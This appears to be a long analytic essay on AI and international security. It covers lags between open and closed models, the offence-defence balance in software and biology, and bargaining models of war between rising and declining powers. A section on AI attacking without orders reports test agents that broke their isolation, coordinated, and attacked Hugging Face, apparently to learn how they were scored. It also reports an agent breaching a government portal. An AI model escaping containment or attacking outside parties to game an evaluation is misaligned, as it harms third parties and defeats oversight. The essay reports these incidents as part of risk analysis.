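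Estimates of the lag in months depend on the method. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, although the margins of error overlap. The lag is probably best given as a range of four to eight months.

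Tests of hacking ability give similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American models. It put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI cautions that the result does not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two American models made in April 2026, or how far they lag in other abilities.

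Later tests do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, six to seven months behind in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

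There is weaker evidence that leads have started to compound. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has also argued that a temporary lead could become durable. Both sources have an interest in these claims, since Anthropic was seeking investors and Amodei advocates export controls. So far the followers have stayed within months of the leaders, although Anthropic's prediction concerns future generations of models.

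Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check on whether AI progress is speeding up. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score rose by about 10 points a year. From GPT-5 to the two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it rose at a rate of 12 or 13 points a year. This is faster, but far from the runaway growth in the dominance argument. The scores also don't show how much of the rise came from AI helping its developers and how much came from more chips, money and staff.

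### Whether short lags mean parity

On one reading, these figures show that a world of rival powers is already fairly balanced. Several companies and at least two countries can build systems close to the best. Followers have kept up despite export controls, and they often charge much less for their models. At the present pace, a lead of four to eight months is too short for the leader to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and no company has gained anything like military dominance from being ahead.

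The other reading is that lags measured now are a poor guide to a period of much faster progress. A four-month lag gives the leader a small advantage if capability doubles every year and a sixteenfold one if it doubles every month. Followers would have to shorten their lag as progress sped up just to keep the capability gap constant, and recent figures do not show them doing so. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew slightly over seven months, from about 7 points to 8.

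The published figures may also understate the leader's advantage. They compare released models, while the systems that companies use internally may be further ahead. Followers probably catch up partly by copying, which would be harder if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Followers with the right algorithms might still lack chips. Plan A estimates that the United States starts with about ten times as many chips as China, so the same discovery would speed up American research much more.

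The present balance is therefore good evidence that leads do not become decisive while humans set the pace of research, but it is weak evidence about what happens once they no longer do. The situation would be more worrying if followers took longer to catch up as progress accelerated, or if companies began to keep their best systems for internal research. It would be more reassuring if followers stayed within a few months of the leader while AI was clearly doing most of the research.

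### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

If a decisive lead is possible, the leader could still try to convince other countries that it would show restraint. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening another country's survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They examine how the United States might convince others of its restraint and so reduce the risk that a rival attacks first.

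A promise the leader in AI makes today has to hold in a future where the leader has far more power, and where penalties that now seem large may look trivial. The leader's intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

Expensive gestures of peace do not solve these problems. An aggressive government would willingly make them too, since it would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it could dominate. A penalty imposed only if a government breaks its word works better, but in Patell and Guest's model it deters an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance were worth $100 trillion, the threat of losing a $1 trillion deposit would not deter such a leader. A country would also care less about its reputation once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

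The leader could instead make domination impossible, for example by building AI that refuses to help with it. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and people with access to a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Rivals would have to confirm that no secret system existed. They would also worry about ordinary research, since an AI that never designed a weapon might still invent something others could turn into one.

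Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures in the meantime. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials known for restraint, and Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action. But one past proposal to strengthen Congress's role covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-run weapons might meet neither condition.

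More speculatively, the United States could put valuable assets at risk by keeping many of its chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked, much as under Plan A. It could also build weapons that work only in defence. A missile that had to detect whether its owner had been attacked would be easy to deceive. It would be simpler for a missile to detect that it had entered a rival's airspace and switch off. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they are unsure that it should.

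Reassurance may be more likely to work on a rival that is uncertain about the danger it faces. Suppose China's leaders see a 40% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it first, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. The combined risk is 12%. If they would attack to avoid any risk above 10%, lowering the last figure from 60% to 40% would reduce the total to 8% and prevent war. The United States could then reassure them without proving that it would never dominate anyone.

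Restraint also has to last only as long as the lead. If every four-year term brought a 5% chance of a government willing to use a decisive advantage, the chance of at least one such government would be about 10% over eight years and 46% over 48. A few years of restraint might give rivals time to catch up or negotiate, but a lead that lasted for decades would leave them dependent on the character of every future American government.

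## Whether small groups and runaway systems can be kept from causing mass harm

Even if no power gained a decisive lead, a small group or an AI system acting without orders could cause a catastrophe. Treaties and threats of retaliation do little to restrain either, so safety depends mostly on whether defences can stop an attack.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The offence-defence balance is a measure of how cheap and effective attack is compared with defence. It can shift when both sides spend more, even without new weapons. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, extra spending helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because an invader can go around it, so doubling the spending to cover the whole border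 makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

Their software example concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. On average, the attacker is left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

usable flaws. In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 to use if each side finds 10, and 25 if each side finds 50. If each side finds 90, the number falls back to 9. Better AI tools help both sides search, so they could make software more dangerous before they make it safer.

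This result assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *f*, the attacker keeps *A* × (1 − *fD*/*N*) flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 60% | If they fix 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 41 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

If defenders fix fewer than half of the flaws they find, better search tools keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw. Repairing flaws quickly can therefore matter more than finding them quickly.

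The formula makes two other assumptions, one that understates the defender's prospects and one that overstates them. It treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated, but people who use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender, who can fix the flaws the attacker was going to use. The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so defence wins in the long run only if people remove flaws faster than they create them.

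Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if attackers invest and a company does not, the attackers gain the advantage, regardless of which side would have had it at higher levels of spending. Organisations with old systems and few security staff are particularly at risk.

The same pattern can appear elsewhere if the number of openings is limited, the defender can cover all of them, and a covered opening is nearly safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions and missile defence probably does not. They leave pathogens to later work.

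### What AI can do to a computer network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of an Anthropic model in April 2026. The most demanding test the model completed, The Last Ones, requires taking over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

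AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower was new. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then exceeded that trend.

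The simulated networks were easy targets because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the AI started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack a weakly defended business without human help, but AISI cannot tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Well-defended organisations rely on several layers of protection. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each layer, and the layers fail independently. With three layers, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With five layers, the chance is 1%. But if better AI raised the chance of passing each layer to 30%, the attacker would have a 91% chance of getting through five layers. Extra layers therefore protect well against more frequent attacks, but much less well against more skilful ones.

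### What defenders achieved with the same models

Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public and shared it with about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. When AISI used several leading models to attack a test copy of its own systems, every model found something worth repairing.

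The best result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, up from 22 found with an earlier model two releases before. Mozilla's engineers have seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model cannot, and none that an elite human researcher could not have found. They conclude that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. But they warn that AI could also write code too complicated for people to understand, and so add flaws as fast as other AI finds them.

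Software that volunteers maintain has fared much worse. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said it was still early, it had probably missed some repairs, and many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

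The backlog has grown since then. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings of all severities by November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed. It had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Some findings were also poor. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

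The figure of 217 must leave out many fixes, since Firefox alone had fixed 271 flaws by May. But the true number would have to be enormously higher for volunteer projects to be fixing half of the flaws AI finds in them. If they fix less than half, the formula above implies that finding more flaws would help attackers as soon as they had equally good tools. So far, few attackers seem to have used these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks that used only two of them.

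Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic claimed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that it finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic has published too little for anyone to check its claims. AISI's tests partly support him, since GPT-5.5 soon matched the first Mythos Preview's three completed attacks. If he is right, restricting the model gave defenders less of a head start than it seemed to.

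More help for maintainers is coming. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five industry projects launched between May and July 2026 to speed up repairs. In July the American government also started Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and coordinate patches. Maintainers need this help because their workload has grown. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws to the Linux security list. The duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they also suggest that an attacker with those tools would find many flaws that defenders already know about.

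### A short head start

Restricting a model to defenders gives them a head start only until attackers have a comparable one. On hacking tests, the best open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. With a six-month head start, defenders would have an eighth of the flaws left to repair if they halved the number every two months, but half left if each halving took six months.

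A patch also protects people only after they install it. Developers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now works less well. AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, and the patch may be one of those clues. Hospitals and factories that take months to update their equipment would be most exposed just after a patch is released.

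Better AI may not help defenders if attack is much easier than defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable system might fail to find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker system. In such a field, a six-month lead gives defenders time to restrict access to materials, but perhaps not to find a cure.

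### Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

The best evidence on biological attacks is a randomised trial from mid-2025. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. On the main measure, completing the core series of tasks, about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group succeeded, which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

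The result shows that mid-2025 AI models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not rule out AI nearly doubling the chance of success. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could benefit more because they already have the manual skills. The models are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

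A terrorist group would also need to obtain a dangerous pathogen, grow enough of it and release it effectively. Each step gives the authorities a chance to intervene. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Biological defences

The first defence is to stop attackers from buying what they need. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this, but most countries do not legally require it. Screening by most suppliers is much less effective than screening by all of them, because an attacker can look for one that does not check. An attacker can also split an order between several companies or make the DNA on a benchtop machine.

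Another defence is to notice an outbreak early. Many cities began testing sewage for the coronavirus during the pandemic, and some now look for other known diseases. Finding an unknown pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in each sample and watching for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. Researchers have shown that this can work, but few places do it routinely.

Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. Even in that time, an unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold, and making and distributing the doses would take longer still.

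Other measures therefore have to slow the disease in the meantime. Good masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified. American engineers published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary, and most buildings do not meet it. Stocks of high-quality masks for essential workers would cost little compared with a pandemic, but governments tend to let them run down.

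These physical barriers come closest to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. There are too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each, but they reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food, touch and insects. A society could in principle protect all these routes. Investment could therefore improve defence in biology as it does in software, but most of that investment has not yet been made.

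### When an AI system attacks without orders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in 2026, an AI agent breached an Australian government portal.

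Neither incident came close to mass harm, but they show that an AI system can attack an outside organisation when neither its developer nor its user wants it to. Such a system might do serious damage without destruction being its goal, for example by disabling a hospital's computers because they kept it from completing a task.

Incidents like these would be more dangerous between rival powers. If hundreds of agents in an American data centre broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would see a large, skilful and coordinated attack from American territory. The American government might know nothing about it and be unable to explain it for a week, which is a long time in a crisis between nuclear powers. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed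 it.

A rival might not believe even a prompt and truthful explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway AI. Suppose one power's AI agents broke into a rival's important systems ten times a year. If the rival mistook one in twenty of these incidents for a deliberate attack, and one in a hundred such mistakes led to war, the risk of war would be 0.5% a year. That is more than twice the total annual risk that would allow a 90% chance of lasting fifty years.

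The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could reduce this danger if the developer recognised its agents quickly and told its government. Developers could make recognition easier by keeping secure records of what their agents do and giving each agent an identity that others can check. Governments could also agree to keep autonomous agents away from nuclear command systems and power grids, so an intrusion there would be less likely to be accidental.

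### Nielsen and dangerous knowledge

An obedient AI could do more harm than these agents if it worked for someone who wanted to kill. The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks debates about AI have paid too little attention to this risk. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says that if research continues under today's institutions, scientists will likely one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple means of mass destruction like Bostrom's easy nuclear bombs. He thinks superintelligence would bring that discovery much sooner.

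Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever controls it, or to the system itself if nobody does. Deep understanding of nature has good and bad uses that are hard to separate. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern medicine and electronics as well as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence may therefore be dangerous even if a robot rebellion is implausible.

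Developers can train AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that these limits will last. Armies will want systems without them, and so will some people who believe that AI should tell the whole truth. Others can remove the limits. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

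Sceptics also say that hardly anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen answers with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. A historian he quotes says police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it carried them out badly. AI could give such groups the skill they have lacked.

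The reply that Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies will adapt, as they usually have. Governments can control laboratory equipment, watch for dangerous groups and use AI to improve their defences. He expects this to work well at first, but fears that dangerous discoveries will later come too suddenly for institutions to keep up. In a postscript, he imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but law and government improved as well. Nielsen accepts this, but thinks it would be foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough again.

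One of his own examples suggests a further reply. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb. As far as anyone knows, no private group has built one, perhaps because governments guard the scarce materials it needs. Such controls are less reassuring in biology because pathogens reproduce.

Nielsen also accepts that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what defences exist. For example, a virus is harmless to a population immune to it. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. Someone who expects many such recipes has good reason to prefer a strict agreement or a central authority to a world that relies on defence.

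His most controversial claim is that research on aligning AI may have made catastrophe more likely. Training AI to follow human wishes made ChatGPT polite enough to become popular, and its success drew money into the race to superintelligence. He would prefer people to strengthen governments and defences outside the AI companies. Whether he is right depends on how much slower AI progress would have been without alignment research, which nobody knows. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that disobedient AI is already a problem, and better alignment would have prevented it. Defenders also need AI systems they can trust to repair software or monitor networks.

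### What would show that defence is winning

Jason Healey and Tarang Jain have proposed a framework for measuring whether attackers or defenders are winning online. Schneier, in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, describes it as the first to cover the internet as a whole. It tracks trends in the threat from attackers, the vulnerability of systems and the consequences of attacks. Aspen Digital reports that research using these three measures suggests defenders may at last be gaining ground, especially in software security.

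For AI, the clearest good sign would be open-source projects fixing well over half of the flaws that AI finds, and most users installing the fixes before open models could find the same flaws. AISI is adding active defenders to its simulated networks. If new models kept failing against these defenders while getting better at attacking undefended networks, defence would be keeping up. It would be a bad sign if serious attacks began to occur a few weeks after each new open model was released, or if developers still needed days to recognise their own agents.

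Biological defence is harder to judge, because large attacks are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence that the defences work. Governments would have to test them. They could repeat the 2025 trial with each new generation of AI, using more people and including trained biologists. They could also order harmless pieces of dangerous sequences from every DNA supplier to see which companies notice, and hold drills to measure how long it takes to detect a harmless test organism and make a vaccine against it.

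## Whether rivals can keep agreements while the balance of power shifts

Inspections, warning channels and shared defences work only while governments keep their promises. A government that becomes much stronger than its partner may no longer want to keep them, and a partner that sees this coming may act first. Political scientists study this danger as part of the broader question of why states go to war when both could do better by making a deal.

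### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments that know this don't agree beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost each of them 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each side on average, so both prefer any deal that gives the first state between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second state the rest. In general, if state A wins with probability *p*, both sides prefer peace when A's share lies between

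*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B,

where *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' costs of war. A stronger state can demand more, but some acceptable deal exists whenever war is costly and leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a war. It does not explain why the two sides miss the better deal.

Fearon's first answer is private information. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war, and no division of a prize worth 1 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength or to hide the plans that make it strong. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its untested army had improved. The Russians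 would not have believed Japan if it had announced this, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

Some stakes also seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the real difficulty is making the loser of such a lottery accept the result.

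Supreme power over the world also looks indivisible, since only one government can have final authority. But Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks other countries would much prefer a rival's superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war if its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. However, nobody could enforce that guarantee.

This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. The earlier example of a first strike that succeeds more than 80% of the time is one case, because neither power can credibly promise not to attack first. Fearon doubts that this often happens in such a pure form. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not think that one side would want to attack whatever they agreed.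 He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes war more likely by narrowing the range of deals that both sides would keep.

He considers preventive war more important. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it does not expect to be invaded later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once its army had grown. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee will become worthless.

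### When power shifts faster than concessions

A rising state can try to buy peace by giving its rival a generous share now. Powell shows when this fails. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, preventive war is certain to look better than any deal when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *Δ* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the increase must be more than 25 percentage points.

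The reason is easiest to see with less patient states. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, and each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's. All the income together is then worth 10. War permanently destroys a fifth of the yield and the winner takes the rest, which is worth 8. If two evenly matched states fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 4 to each.

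Now suppose one of them will have a 90% chance of winning from next year onwards. It could then expect 0.72 a year from a war, so it would never settle for less. The most it can credibly offer its rival is the entire prize this year and 0.28 a year afterwards, which is worth 3.52 in total. The rival does better by attacking now. If the rising state's chance of winning increased only to 70%, that state could offer up to 4.96, and a peaceful deal would be possible. With these figures, preventive war is the rival's better option when that chance rises by more than 33 percentage points in a year.

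A slower rise to the same level does not have to cause war. If the chance of winning went from 50% to 90% in four equal yearly steps, the rising state could give the declining state the whole prize for four years and still prefer this to fighting. The declining state would receive about 5.3 in total, more than the 4 it could expect from war.

Powell's formula is also reassuring about nuclear powers. If two patient states start with even odds and war would destroy at least a third of the prize, no shift in power is large enough to make preventive war worthwhile. But if an attack would destroy only 2% of the prize, a shift of just over 2 percentage points would be enough. Cyberattacks on a rival's data centres may seem to fit this case, but they would probably only delay the rival, whereas war in Powell's model settles the whole contest.

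Concessions can themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. In Powell's model, a concession makes war certain only if it causes a large, sudden jump in military strength. Selling a rival a limited number of AI chips probably would not cause such a jump, but giving it control of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, might.

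A state can also be tempted to fight when power is not shifting, because deterrence costs money every year. In the example with even odds, peace is worth 0.5 a year to each state before it pays for its armed forces, and war is worth 0.4 on average. If a state had to spend more than 0.1 a year on deterrence forever, and expected to need no army after winning, it would prefer to fight. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. It matters for a long reflection because a rivalry that governments can afford for ten years may look much less attractive if they expect it to last for centuries.

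### What fast AI progress would do

An arms race in which both sides double their capabilities every year need not hinder bargaining, because their relative power may not change. We can see what rate of relative change would be dangerous by assuming that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power, and keeping the other figures from Powell's example. Attacking now is still worth 4 to the declining state.

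| Yearly growth in the rising state's relative power | Its chance of winning after one year | Most it can credibly offer its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 56% | 6.0 |
| Twofold | 67% | 5.2 |
| Fourfold | 80% | 4.2 |
| Eightfold | 89% | 3.6 |

Peaceful deals disappear when one side's relative power grows more than fivefold in a year. Ordinary economic growth has never changed the balance between great powers that quickly, but a change in the pace of AI research might. If, within a year, AI capability went from doubling yearly to doubling monthly, the advantage of a leader four months ahead would grow more than twelvefold, from 1.3 times to 16 times.

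However, capability in AI research is not the same as military power. Fearon himself doubts that the balance would shift so far. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. A country might therefore become far richer and better armed than its rival and still be unable to invade it safely.

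Delaney is more worried. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One of his readers, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance below 10%. Another expected superintelligence to appear mostly as a harmless commercial product, so that other governments would react as they did to the spread of computers rather than to the atomic bomb. Even if the lower estimate is right, a war could still break out, because governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, as Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter of the RAND collection.

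Preventive war also becomes less likely if governments can choose whether to let power shift. In a 2014 paper, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the largest and fastest shifts usually come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A rival that can see the investment can deter it without a war by threatening to attack. War becomes likely when the investment is hard to see, and the rival may attack a programme that does not exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. This argument supports the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but only if states can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI research.

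In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed for the same reason. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and countries cut corners. In Powell's model, a short race also gives the leader less time to compensate its rivals, which is another reason to go slowly. Openness would help with private information, but if it revealed a coming eightfold shift in power, the declining side would know exactly when to attack.

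Fearon's and Powell's theories predict that a rising state will keep the peace while it waits to become stronger, but *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that Germany and Japan were both rising when they went to war before and during the Second World War. Other states may influence whether a rising state expects to keep rising. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil. American limits on chip exports are much milder, but they too could persuade a growing power that it has less to gain from waiting.

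A leader could avoid these dangers by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that in the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. AI would make sharing easier in one way, since a government can copy an algorithm or model weights to another country within hours. If a breakthrough raised the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, sharing enough of it to limit the rise to 20 percentage points would make peace possible again in Powell's example. Plan A would narrow the American lead in much the same way, which is why Washington might refuse it.

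### Whether AI could make promises easier to keep

Rival AI systems might be able to prove things to each other that human leaders cannot. Clifton describes several possibilities in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). An AGI could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood which promises the AGI was bound to keep. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

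Such systems could negotiate using secret information without revealing it to each other's side. If one side's strength depended on a hidden weapon, each AGI could let copies of itself examine the other side's copies in isolation, and the copies could report back only the odds of victory and a fair division. If Japan and Russia had been able to do this in 1904, Japan could have demonstrated its strength without revealing its plan of attack. Two governments might get part of the same benefit from a neutral AI arbiter that they had built and tested jointly. Each would tell the arbiter its secrets, and the arbiter would publish only a recommended settlement.

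An arbiter could solve an information problem more easily than a commitment problem. If it announced that one side would be far stronger next year, the other would still have the same reason to attack. And a government could override or replace its AI system after signing, so a promise that binds the system would not bind the government. Delaney hopes that better lie detection might help by showing whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign, but even a perfect lie detector could not show what a future leader will want.

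Better information does not always make peace more likely, either. In Powell's example from the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, but grew surer that it could not satisfy him as it learned more. Monitoring that revealed a rival's real aims could likewise show that no acceptable deal was available.

Clifton gives reasons why even very capable AI systems might fight. They may learn to wage war before they learn to inspect one another. A system that spent months making itself more transparent might fall behind a rival that did not. Others may also find it too hard to verify whether a very complex system is willing to fight, because they could predict its behaviour only by running long and expensive simulations.

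Another danger is that each side will commit to a demand and expect the other to give way. Suppose two AI negotiators must each commit to demanding a share of 0.55 or 0.45 before learning the other's choice. If both demand 0.45, they split evenly. If only one demands 0.55, it gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. If both demand 0.55, they go to war, which is worth 0.4 to each. A negotiator therefore does better to demand 0.55 if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If both think so, they go to war, although each would have preferred to accept 0.45.

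Making war more destructive reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Even if war left both sides with nothing, a side would still gain on average by making a bold demand when the other was less than 10% likely to make one. If each side made bold demands 10% of the time, each negotiation would carry a 1% chance of disaster. With one such negotiation a year, the risk would be about five times the total annual risk that allows a 90% chance of lasting fifty years.

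Clifton adds that slightly more credible promises could make matters worse, because systems that can bind themselves to carry out threats may make more of them. Training could also make systems prone to conflict, since a system rewarded for doing better than its opponents may learn to accept losses in order to inflict larger ones. He suggests removing such incentives and training systems to be cautious about early commitments. Negotiators could also agree in advance on a backup procedure in case their demands are incompatible. In the example above, a rule that two bold demands lead to an even split would remove the risk of war, but also the penalty for being bold.

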